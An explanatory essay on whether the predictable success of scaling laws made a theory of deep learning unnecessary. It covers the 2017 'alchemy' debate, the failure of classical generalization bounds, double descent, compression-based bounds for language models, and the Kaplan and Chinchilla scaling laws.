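# Did the success of scaling show that deep learning needs no theory?

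## What did the calls for theory ask for, and what would show that they were right?

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems, including chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the structure of proteins. A neural network is a large adjustable formula. Practitioners show it examples, and an algorithm adjusts it until the output improves, so nobody has to write out instructions for the task. In 2017 two prominent researchers complained publicly that nobody knew why the method worked, and asked their colleagues to put more effort into understanding it. Over the following years companies built much larger networks, trained them on much more data, and found that performance improved along smooth curves. Nobody had derived those curves from a theory, and many people concluded that no theory was needed. Whether they were right depends on what the theory was for,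 which the original debate left rather vague.

### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions or more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. These detectors arise in training without a programmer specifying them.

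To train a network, developers need a number that measures how badly it is doing, and that number is the loss. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next: about 0.7 if the model gave that token one chance in two, about 4.6 if it gave one chance in a hundred. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text. Training repeats one small step a great many times:

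θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is all the parameters together and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training starts, like the number of layers and their width.

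Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A language model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Most of the text is used in pretraining, the general first stage, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics.

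Developers want a model to generalize, which means performing well on data it has not trained on. A low loss on the training text is not enough to show this, since a big enough network could memorize the text.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers know the exact update rule and can record every weight at every step. They argue that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. Knowing the rule for one step does not tell anyone where millions of steps through a space of billions of dimensions will end without running the training.

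### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received a "test of time" award at NIPS, the field's main conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". He credited the alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, but they had also believed that they could make gold. He was troubled that machine-learning methods of this kind were moving into healthcare, elections and public debate.

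Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who ran AI research at Facebook at the time, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. Engineering artifacts, he wrote, have almost always come before the theory of them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He explained that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He compared sticking to what one can prove to looking for lost car keys under the street light. He thought the complaint dangerous because the same attitude had once led researchers to drop neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs.

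Rahimi and Recht had asked for something more modest. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted within days, they explained that by rigor they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, and they did not want the field to slow down. Their examples were small and practical. In one, changing the order in which software added numbers could lead training to a very different solution. Another, they admitted, had turned out to be an ordinary software bug. The following year, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues suggested practices such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter.

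Much of the work on scaling is careful measurement, in which researchers vary one quantity at a time and fit a curve. By the standard of the addendum, that is a good part of what Rahimi and Recht were asking for, so it is odd to count it as refuting them. It does refute a different view, that engineers should not rely on a method until someone has proved that it works.

LeCun's history is mostly sound but has at least one exception. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) cites Alan Turing's theory of computation, which described a universal computing machine before anyone had built an electronic one. LeCun's best case is the steam engine, whose theory came later. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the highest efficiency that any engine running between two given temperatures can reach, and in the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's cycle when he conceived his own engine.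 So theory that arrives late can still change what people build, which LeCun did not deny. He called understanding a good thing and told Rahimi to go and work on it.

### Guarantees, predictions and mechanisms

People who say that nobody understands deep learning may have any of three complaints in mind.

Classical learning theorists sought guarantees, which are theorems that hold for every case within their assumptions. Some guarantee that training will reach the lowest possible loss. Others, called generalization bounds, limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. LeCun had guarantees in mind when he recalled that neural networks once lost favour for having "no guarantees of convergence". Guarantees are strong because they cover the worst case, but for the same reason they can be useless in practice. For example, a theorem may show only that a model will err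 on at most 100 per cent of new examples, which is true of any model.

A predictive theory tries to calculate in advance what will typically happen, rather than what could happen in the worst case. Simon and colleagues want a theory of this kind and call it "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics. In one of their examples, the loss near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ is ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point, and one training step with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Experimenters found that when each step uses the whole training set, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and hovers there, although one would have expected training either to stay well below that limit or to diverge. Theorists later explained that the curvature hovers because the oscillations push the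 network towards flatter regions. Why it climbs in realistic networks is still an open question.

Theorists get such results by studying models much simpler than any in commercial use, which is the habit LeCun mocked. One theorist defended it in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), arguing that the lit area is a sensible place to start for someone who wants to map the terrain and not only find the keys.

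A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computations by which one particular trained model produces its behaviour. Such explanations are needed because neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, so their makers typically do not know how a model performs a given task. Researchers look for the features that a network represents and the circuits that combine them. Simon and colleagues compare this research to biology and their own to physics, and they note that mechanistic research is still largely qualitative.

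Success at one of these does little to help with the others. A developer might calculate a model's loss to three decimal places without knowing why it gave a user false medical advice. An interpretability researcher who traced the circuit behind that advice might still be unable to tell whether training on twice the data would have helped.

A scaling law, the empirical formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute, is none of the three. Researchers can use it to make predictions, but they find its constants by fitting a curve to earlier training runs, and no one can yet calculate them in advance for realistic models. Simon and colleagues compare it to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used before anyone could explain why they held. Rosenfeld made the same comparison earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), and hoped to "graduate" from Kepler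 to Newton.

The actual history makes the comparison stronger than the textbook version does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, nobody regarded Kepler's rules as established laws before Newton published the *Principia* in 1687. Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the orbits, all about equally accurate, and Kepler's could misplace a planet by as much as a quarter of the Moon's width. Astronomers could not tell from the observations which method to prefer. Newton showed that a force weakening with the square of the distance produces an elliptical orbit. He also saw that the planets must depart from their ellipses because they pull on one another, and in the eighteenth century his successors calculated many of those departures.

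Theory thus gave astronomers a reason to choose one formula over others that fitted equally well, and let them predict where it would fail. A developer with a scaling law can't do either, and two curves that match on every model trained so far may give different predictions for one a hundred times larger. Nguyen adds that the regularities of deep learning hold only within closely related settings, whereas the same gravity acts at the Earth's surface and on the Moon. Still, Kepler's rules were far more accurate than what came before, and an astronomer who only wanted to know where to point the telescope could mostly do without Newton's theory.

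### Needed for what?

If theory were necessary for progress, a field without it would eventually stall, and the success of scaling is the obvious evidence that deep learning did not. Even Simon and colleagues, who advocate theory, wrote in 2026, after nearly a decade of rapid improvement, that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Anyone who predicted in 2017 that the field would soon run out of tricks was wrong, but Rahimi and Recht made no such prediction.

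Developers might also need theory to predict what a training run will produce before they pay for it. A fitted curve may be enough to predict the loss, even without an explanation of why it holds. But customers want a model that can write working code or summarise a contract, and regulators want to know whether it can help someone make a weapon. If such abilities follow smoothly from the loss, the curve is enough. If they do not, or if the old curve does not fit a new way of training, developers again have to find out by experiment.

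A more modest aim is to make training reliable and cheap, and the case for theory here gets stronger as models grow. A researcher can try fifty learning rates on a small network and keep the best, but no one can do that with a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Each bad setting or failed run therefore costs more as models grow. A rule that someone derived mathematically and that engineers then used to save money would be evidence that theory helps. muP, a recipe for carrying hyperparameters over from narrow networks to wide ones, is one candidate. Cases in which engineers fixed the trouble by trial and error would be evidence against the need for theory.

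Rahimi stressed safety. In a passage quoted by Live Science, he wrote that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for the systems that he and his colleagues were by then building. A predictable loss is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the loss is an average over a vast number of tokens, and a model with an excellent average can still behave badly in rare situations that matter a great deal. Simon and colleagues add the political argument that it is difficult to regulate a technology no one can describe clearly. Examples of misbehaving models would show that developers need something, but to prove the case for theory, one would also have to show that understanding, and not just more testing or better training data, helps them prevent the misbehaviour or at least catch it.

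Successful scaling can weaken the argument that progress requires theory while strengthening the arguments from cost and safety. Suppose a company trains its next model with ten times the compute, and the loss falls as the scaling curve predicted. The company has made progress without theory, but it has also risked ten times as much compute on settings it could not test at full size. If the new model is more capable, users will trust it with more, so any hidden fault will do more damage.

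### The history that did not happen

The case for scaling is strongest on progress, but even there, the field might have advanced faster or more cheaply with theory than it did without it. No one can test this by rerunning the years since 2017 with more of the money and talent spent on understanding.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her examples from the early history of computing include ideas that eventually succeeded but looked like failures for a time because the machines did not suit them. If large networks owe some of their success to suiting the available chips, that success is a poor guide to what a different line of research might have achieved.

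LeCun also relied on a counterfactual. When he blamed the demand for proofs for the lost decade of neural networks, he implied that the field would have gone further without it. That is plausible, but we can't rerun history to test it either. This doesn't help the defenders of theory. They can't count discoveries that theory might have produced as evidence for it, and if they blame every setback on missing theory, no setback could ever count against them.

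Smaller comparisons are more useful because people can make them. An engineer can train the same network twice with the same amount of compute, once with settings derived from theory and once with settings found by trial and error. A forecaster can use the curve to record a prediction for a model that does not exist yet, then check it once the model is trained.

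## Why could the learning theory of 2017 not explain large networks?

The generalization bounds of classical learning theory mostly have the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term

where the test error is the share of new examples that a classifier gets wrong. For a classifier that someone fixed in advance, such a bound is easy to prove. Its error rate on 50,000 randomly chosen images will be close to its error rate on all such images, for the same reason that a large poll comes close to the election result. But a training algorithm picks the classifier after processing the images. In a large class of classifiers a few will do well on those 50,000 images by luck, and the algorithm searches for exactly the ones that do well. The usual remedy was to prove that the two error rates are close for every classifier in the class at once, which theorists call uniform convergence. A richer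 class leaves more room for luck, so its complexity term is larger.

Theorists mostly measured the richness of a class of functions by its VC dimension or its Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can separate three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie in a row, but can't separate any set of four points in all sixteen ways. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. A coin toss labels each training example +1 or −1, and the complexity is the agreement between these labels and the function in the class that fits them best, averaged over many rounds of tosses. It is 1 for a class that can match any sequence of tosses and about 0 for a class with a single function.

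For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples, the complexity term in the bound is of the order of √(d/n), leaving aside constants and a logarithm. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, has 1,649,402 parameters. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, provides 50,000 training images. If the number of parameters stands in for d, the term is √(1,649,402/50,000), or about 5.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require about 165 million images, yet the network trained on 50,000 classifies between 86 and 89 per cent of new images correctly.

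A theorist could still hope that this way of counting overstated the complexity of large networks, and that a better measure would show that they were simple.

### Networks that memorize noise

A year before the alchemy speech, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made that hope much harder to hold in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one, so a horse might be labeled a ship, and trained the same networks with the same hyperparameters. The networks memorized the random labels even though these had no connection with the images, and training took only a few times as long as with the true labels.

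The figures below are for networks trained without regularization. Regularization techniques, such as penalizing large weights, discourage a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
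|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The team also replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with random pixels. The networks fitted these too, and the loss began to fall sooner than it did for real pictures with random labels, perhaps because images of random noise differ from one another more than real pictures of the same class do.

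Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can fit labels assigned by coin toss. Since the networks could fit random labels perfectly, their Rademacher complexity must be close to 1, the highest possible value, and the bound is useless. The experiment also rules out a much wider range of measures. The architecture, size and training algorithm were identical in both CIFAR-10 runs, so any measure that depends only on these has the same value in both. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points. A bound built on such a measure must allow for a gap of 90 points whatever the labels are, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. Uniform stability, which measures how far replacing one training example can change the result, fails for the same reason, because it does not depend on the labels. Recht and another member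 of the team, Moritz Hardt, had used stability to derive a bound shortly before.

Regularization did not explain why large networks generalize. Inception V3 still fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels with two common regularizers switched on, and the networks still generalized well from the true labels with all regularizers switched off. Small weights could not fully explain it either. In a linear model for recognizing handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent but raised the overall size of the weights from about 220 to 390. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

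The experiment did not rule out measures that depend on the particular network training produces. Theorists soon devised many such measures, often based on how far the weights had moved from their random starting values.

### Bounds that grew with the data

A guarantee should at least improve with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the new bounds did. They trained five-layer networks on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training examples correctly by a wide margin. Each doubling of the data cut the test error by about a quarter but raised two of the leading bounds by about 60 per cent. The weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit, and that movement counts as complexity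 in the bounds. The bounds did better with larger batches, so the problem was partly specific to the training settings.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case that no refinement of such bounds can handle. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and a great many noise coordinates, which are random. The classifier multiplies every coordinate by a weight and takes the sign of the total. After one training step, the signal weights have the correct signs, while the noise weights hold the sum of the noise from all the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The noise in a new example is unrelated to this stored noise, so the products nearly cancel. The signal therefore determines the sign of the total, and the classifier is almost always right.

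If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the labels the same, the classifier almost certainly gets every example wrong. The signal still contributes 4 towards the right answer, but each example's noise is now the opposite of the noise stored in the weights, so it contributes about 32 towards the wrong answer. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise was equally likely to have either sign.

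Uniform convergence requires training and test error to be close for every classifier in the class, on all but a few very unusual datasets. A theorist may shrink the class as far as possible, to just the classifiers that training produces. Each of these has a test error below some tiny ε, but for nearly every one there is still an ordinary dataset on which it misclassifies every example. The theorist cannot exclude all these datasets as unusual, because the excluded datasets must be the same for all classifiers, and each classifier has its own bad one. The best possible bound on the gap between training and test error is therefore at least 1 − ε, although the true gap is almost zero.

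They found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to classify points in a thousand dimensions by whether they lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when it had been trained on 60,000 points, though it classified new points well.

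For these examples, the argument rules out every bound that limits the gap in both directions, as practically all existing bounds did. It does not rule out bounds that work in only one direction, networks trained with explicit regularization, or proofs that avoid uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to obtain one-directional bounds, however. They only conjecture that ordinary networks resemble the examples. They suspect that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but full of tiny irregularities, which do no harm on new data but prevent a proof by uniform convergence. Three years later, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation, despite what it described as a large effort.

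### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that as a model grows, its test error falls, rises and then falls again, a result they called double descent. The error peaks at about the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly. The curve familiar from introductory courses is a U, with no second fall. On that account, a growing model first captures more of the real pattern in the data and then begins to fit the noise as well, so the best model should lie at the bottom of the U.

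Linear regression shows how this can happen. With fewer parameters than data points, a model usually can't fit every point. When the two numbers are equal, there is normally one exact solution, and it has to fit every error in the data, which may take enormous weights. With more parameters than points, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest weights. Adding parameters allows more solutions, so the smallest weights that fit the data tend to shrink. Preetum Nakkiran showed in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) that, with the number of parameters fixed, adding data can make a model worse by bringing the number of points up to the number of parameters, where the error peaks.

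Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent in modern deep networks. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), the second fall in error can occur with longer training as well as with a larger network. This is a problem for theories whose complexity term rises with the size of the class, because their bounds get worse as the model gets better. It is a bigger problem for anyone who took the U-shaped curve as practical advice, because stopping at the bottom of the U could mean missing the second fall.

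Double descent discredits a rule about model size, but it does not explain why large language models work. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the effect most clearly when some training labels were wrong, and less clearly when they stopped training early, as *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

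### The reply from older theory

In the strongest objection to calling deep learning mysterious, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues that theorists have had suitable bounds since the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people paid attention to them. These bounds depend on which classifiers were plausible beforehand, not on the size of the class.

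Before looking at the data, give each classifier h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to no more than 1. For any single classifier, the chance that the training error understates the true error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Choose t separately for each classifier so that this chance equals δP(h), where δ is the total risk of failure one will accept. Added over the whole class, the risks come to no more than δ. Solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every classifier at once:

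test error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Wilson calls this a countable-hypothesis bound. A convenient choice is to halve the weight P(h) for every extra bit needed to write the classifier down, which makes ln 1/P(h) about 0.69 times the length in bits. Anyone can then train a network, compress it and compute the bound from the file size. PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, cover a distribution over good classifiers instead of a single one. They need fewer bits because it does not matter which of those classifiers is picked.

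Such a bound does distinguish between the two experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Memorizing 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the added term about 1.07, so the bound is useless, as it should be for random labels. With true labels a much shorter description may be enough, but for a term of 0.1 the compressed network must fit into about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, while the raw parameters take up several megabytes. Researchers achieve this compression by training only a few numbers, which a fixed random formula expands into all the parameters. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters whose error on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed, with 95 per cent confidence, to be at most 16.6 per cent.

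Wilson also shows that the puzzling behaviour occurs in models other than neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on the higher powers, fits a smooth curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise exactly. The penalties favour simple solutions without excluding complicated ones. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and LeCun co-wrote a paper on it in 1991.

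This is a convincing reply to the claim that no existing theory could accommodate these results. It is a weaker reply to Nagarajan and Kolter, who extended their argument to PAC-Bayes bounds. In their linear example, the noise weights make the classifier's description long, so its bound is useless. Deleting those weights gives an excellent bound, but only for the edited classifier, and they prove that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original. So it matters a good deal how much the compressed network differs from the one people use.

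### Guarantees for language models

For language models the difference was at first very large. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first bounds that beat random guessing. It used the design of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and which OpenAI had released in 2019. The bound guaranteed that the model's first choice for the next token would be wrong at most 96.41 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for guessing. For the ordinary version of the model, the bound was 100 per cent.

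Their bound on the loss corresponds to a model as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing at random among about 4,450. The ordinary GPT-2, which had no useful guarantee, was as uncertain on held-out text as if it were choosing among 20. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical sentences. Part of the difficulty was that the theorem needs independent examples. The words in a document are not independent, so the team had to count whole documents as examples, and there are far fewer documents than words.

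Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count each token as a data point. They kept the preceding text fixed and bounded the model's error if only the next token were drawn again. This gave them 1.2 trillion data points, enough for a meaningful bound on Meta's LLaMA2 models with the weights rounded to two bits each, and these models write good text. The bound guaranteed that the model's top choice for the next token would be wrong at most 47.5 per cent of the time with 7 billion parameters and 58.3 per cent with 70 billion. The larger model predicts better, but its larger file alone adds roughly 20 percentage points to its bound, against 6 for the smaller one. The guarantee also covers only contexts that occur in the data, while users mostly type new ones.

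Developers usually enlarge the data along with the model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by Chinchilla, a scaling law from 2022. The model's file then takes up the same number of bits per training token at every size. Other parts of the bound shrink as models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage. In a typical case, the bound puts the loss on new tokens at most 1.8 above the training loss of about 2. This is informative, because random guessing would give a loss of about 11, but it is far from tight, because the real gap is tiny.

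### Does a bound that holds also explain?

A bound can be valid without explaining why a network generalizes. We can set aside 10,000 images, train a network on the rest, and test it once on those 10,000. The same inequality, now applied to a single classifier fixed in advance, shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) used validation data this way to give guarantees for deep networks that are tighter than almost any in the later literature. They would hold equally well for a network produced by any other method that did not train on the validation data.

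Compression bounds are progress because they connect generalization with a property that anyone can measure. They replace the question of why a network generalizes with the question of why it can both fit the data and be described briefly, which is still open. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". They infer the low complexity partly from the way the loss falls during training, and their forecast for larger models assumes that the Chinchilla law continues to hold. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour more compressible solutions. Theorists are still working on such explanations, as the title of *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) suggests.

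The bounds also cannot guide decisions made before training, because calculating them requires the trained model's training error and compressed size. Once the model is trained, testing it on held-out text gives a more accurate estimate of its performance and takes very little computation.

### Theory's standing when large models arrived

The first widely used scaling laws for language models appeared in January 2020, less than a year after Nagarajan and Kolter's paper. Theorists had little comparable to offer at that point. An engineer who followed the textbook would have kept networks small and avoided fitting the training data exactly, and would have got worse results than one who had never read it. Useful guarantees for language models arrived a year after ChatGPT's release, and they covered a severely weakened version of a model from 2019.

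The attempt to derive guarantees from the richness of a class of functions had failed, but this did not show that theory had nothing to offer. Other theorists were already studying infinitely wide networks, or typical behaviour instead of worst cases. Still, companies were about to spend millions of dollars on single training runs, and they wanted to know what loss they would get for the money. Even a tight generalization bound would not have been enough to predict it, because such a bound limits only the gap between training and test performance, and the companies did not yet know the training loss.

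## How predictable is scaling, and why did that seem to make theory unnecessary?

In December 2017, the month of Rahimi's speech, a team at the Chinese internet company Baidu offered developers a way to forecast how much they would gain from more data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they took subsets of a large training set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at every size. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

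On every task the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^(−b)

where m is the number of training examples. On a chart with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and the exponent b is its steepness. Theorists had derived power laws before, but mostly with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, while the measured exponents lay between about 0.07 and 0.35. In practice that is an enormous difference. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. The Baidu team's word-by-word language models had an exponent of about 0.066, so halving their loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data. Better network designs moved the line down but did not make it steeper. The team asked theorists to explain the exponents.

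They also used the line to find faults in their training runs. When their language models drifted above it on the largest datasets, they tried larger batches and learning rates, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it means the law describes well-tuned runs. A run that misses the line may only have the wrong settings, so the law is harder to refute than it looks.

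### The OpenAI laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) did the same for transformers, the network design behind today's language models. The models had as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it.

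| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, spent as well as possible | 0.050 | 11% |

Other choices mattered little. When the team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. They also found that the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute rises as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text.

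Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not hold forever. Because they recommended adding data slowly as compute grew, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for that amount of text. They calculated that the two laws would start to contradict each other at about a trillion parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules, and hoped someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics".

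### The argument against theory

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its loss landed about where the trend for smaller models pointed, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The case that developers could now do without theory rests on four premises:

1. The loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute.
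2. A lower loss brings the abilities that people want.
3. Developers can carry the recipe to each new scale without knowing why it works.
4. Ability is what matters.

If all four are true, a theory of deep learning would be interesting, but nobody would have to wait for one. Theory might have a practical use if any of the four is false.

The best-known statement of the optimists' view is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, prompted by GPT-3. Branwen argued that simple networks become more capable as they grow, and that complicated designs are mostly unnecessary. To support the second premise, Branwen considered what a model must know to predict text. A model that always chooses the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle improves on one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Once a model has learned spelling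 and grammar, its remaining avoidable loss consists of many such small errors, and removing them takes knowledge of the world and some reasoning. Branwen supported the third premise with a long list of cases in which training became easier and more stable as networks and datasets grew.

The same essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2019 that with enough compute and data the method would do amazing things: "This stuff is like—it's like alchemy!" Sutskever meant the word as praise, unlike Rahimi, who had used it as a reproach.

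But Branwen did not conclude that understanding is pointless. In the essay, Branwen asked why large networks generalize and what explains double descent, and suggested that a big network may behave like an average of many small ones, which favours simple solutions. Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what a still larger model would learn, and added that apparently nobody else knew either. Branwen also did not accept that only ability matters, since the essay includes a complaint that researchers cannot say which achievements should cause alarm.

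Some people who expected the loss to keep falling still doubted the rest of the optimists' case. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) agreed that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but doubted that models would gain them quickly. The abilities might appear only with the last small reductions in loss, which no affordable amount of compute would achieve. According to a note on the draft, its author no longer endorsed all of it.

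*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which people also cite against theory, argues instead against researchers building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge, such as facts about phonemes or the vocal tract in speech recognition, helped for a while, until general methods with far more computation overtook the programs that relied on it. Sutton recommended two general methods, search and learning.

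A theory of learning differs from this kind of knowledge. A theorem about learning rates adds no facts about chess to a program, and it might help someone improve the general methods that Sutton wanted. He came closest to arguing against understanding when he said that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, a mechanistic explanation of a large model may never be short. But his advice was about what to build into a system, and he did not object to studying one after training it.

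So the advocates' texts support the first three premises much better than the conclusion that others drew from them. The premise about loss is the easiest to test, because developers measure loss anyway.

### Chinchilla

Developers took the 2020 advice to heart. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia differed threefold in size, but all of them trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between size and data in three ways:

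- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size of the model within each, and found the bottom of the resulting valley.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

The best model size grew as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, not 0.73. Someone with ten times the compute should therefore make both the model and the dataset about three times larger. In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized according to the older advice.

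The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of limited size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and so for a limited number of steps. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

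Gopher has 280 billion parameters. The team spent nearly the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For these two models the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Too few parameters, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Too little data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

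Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model could only reach a loss of 1.94 on 300 billion tokens. The real Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of a varied test collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues warned that its larger training set may have included some of the test text. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run.

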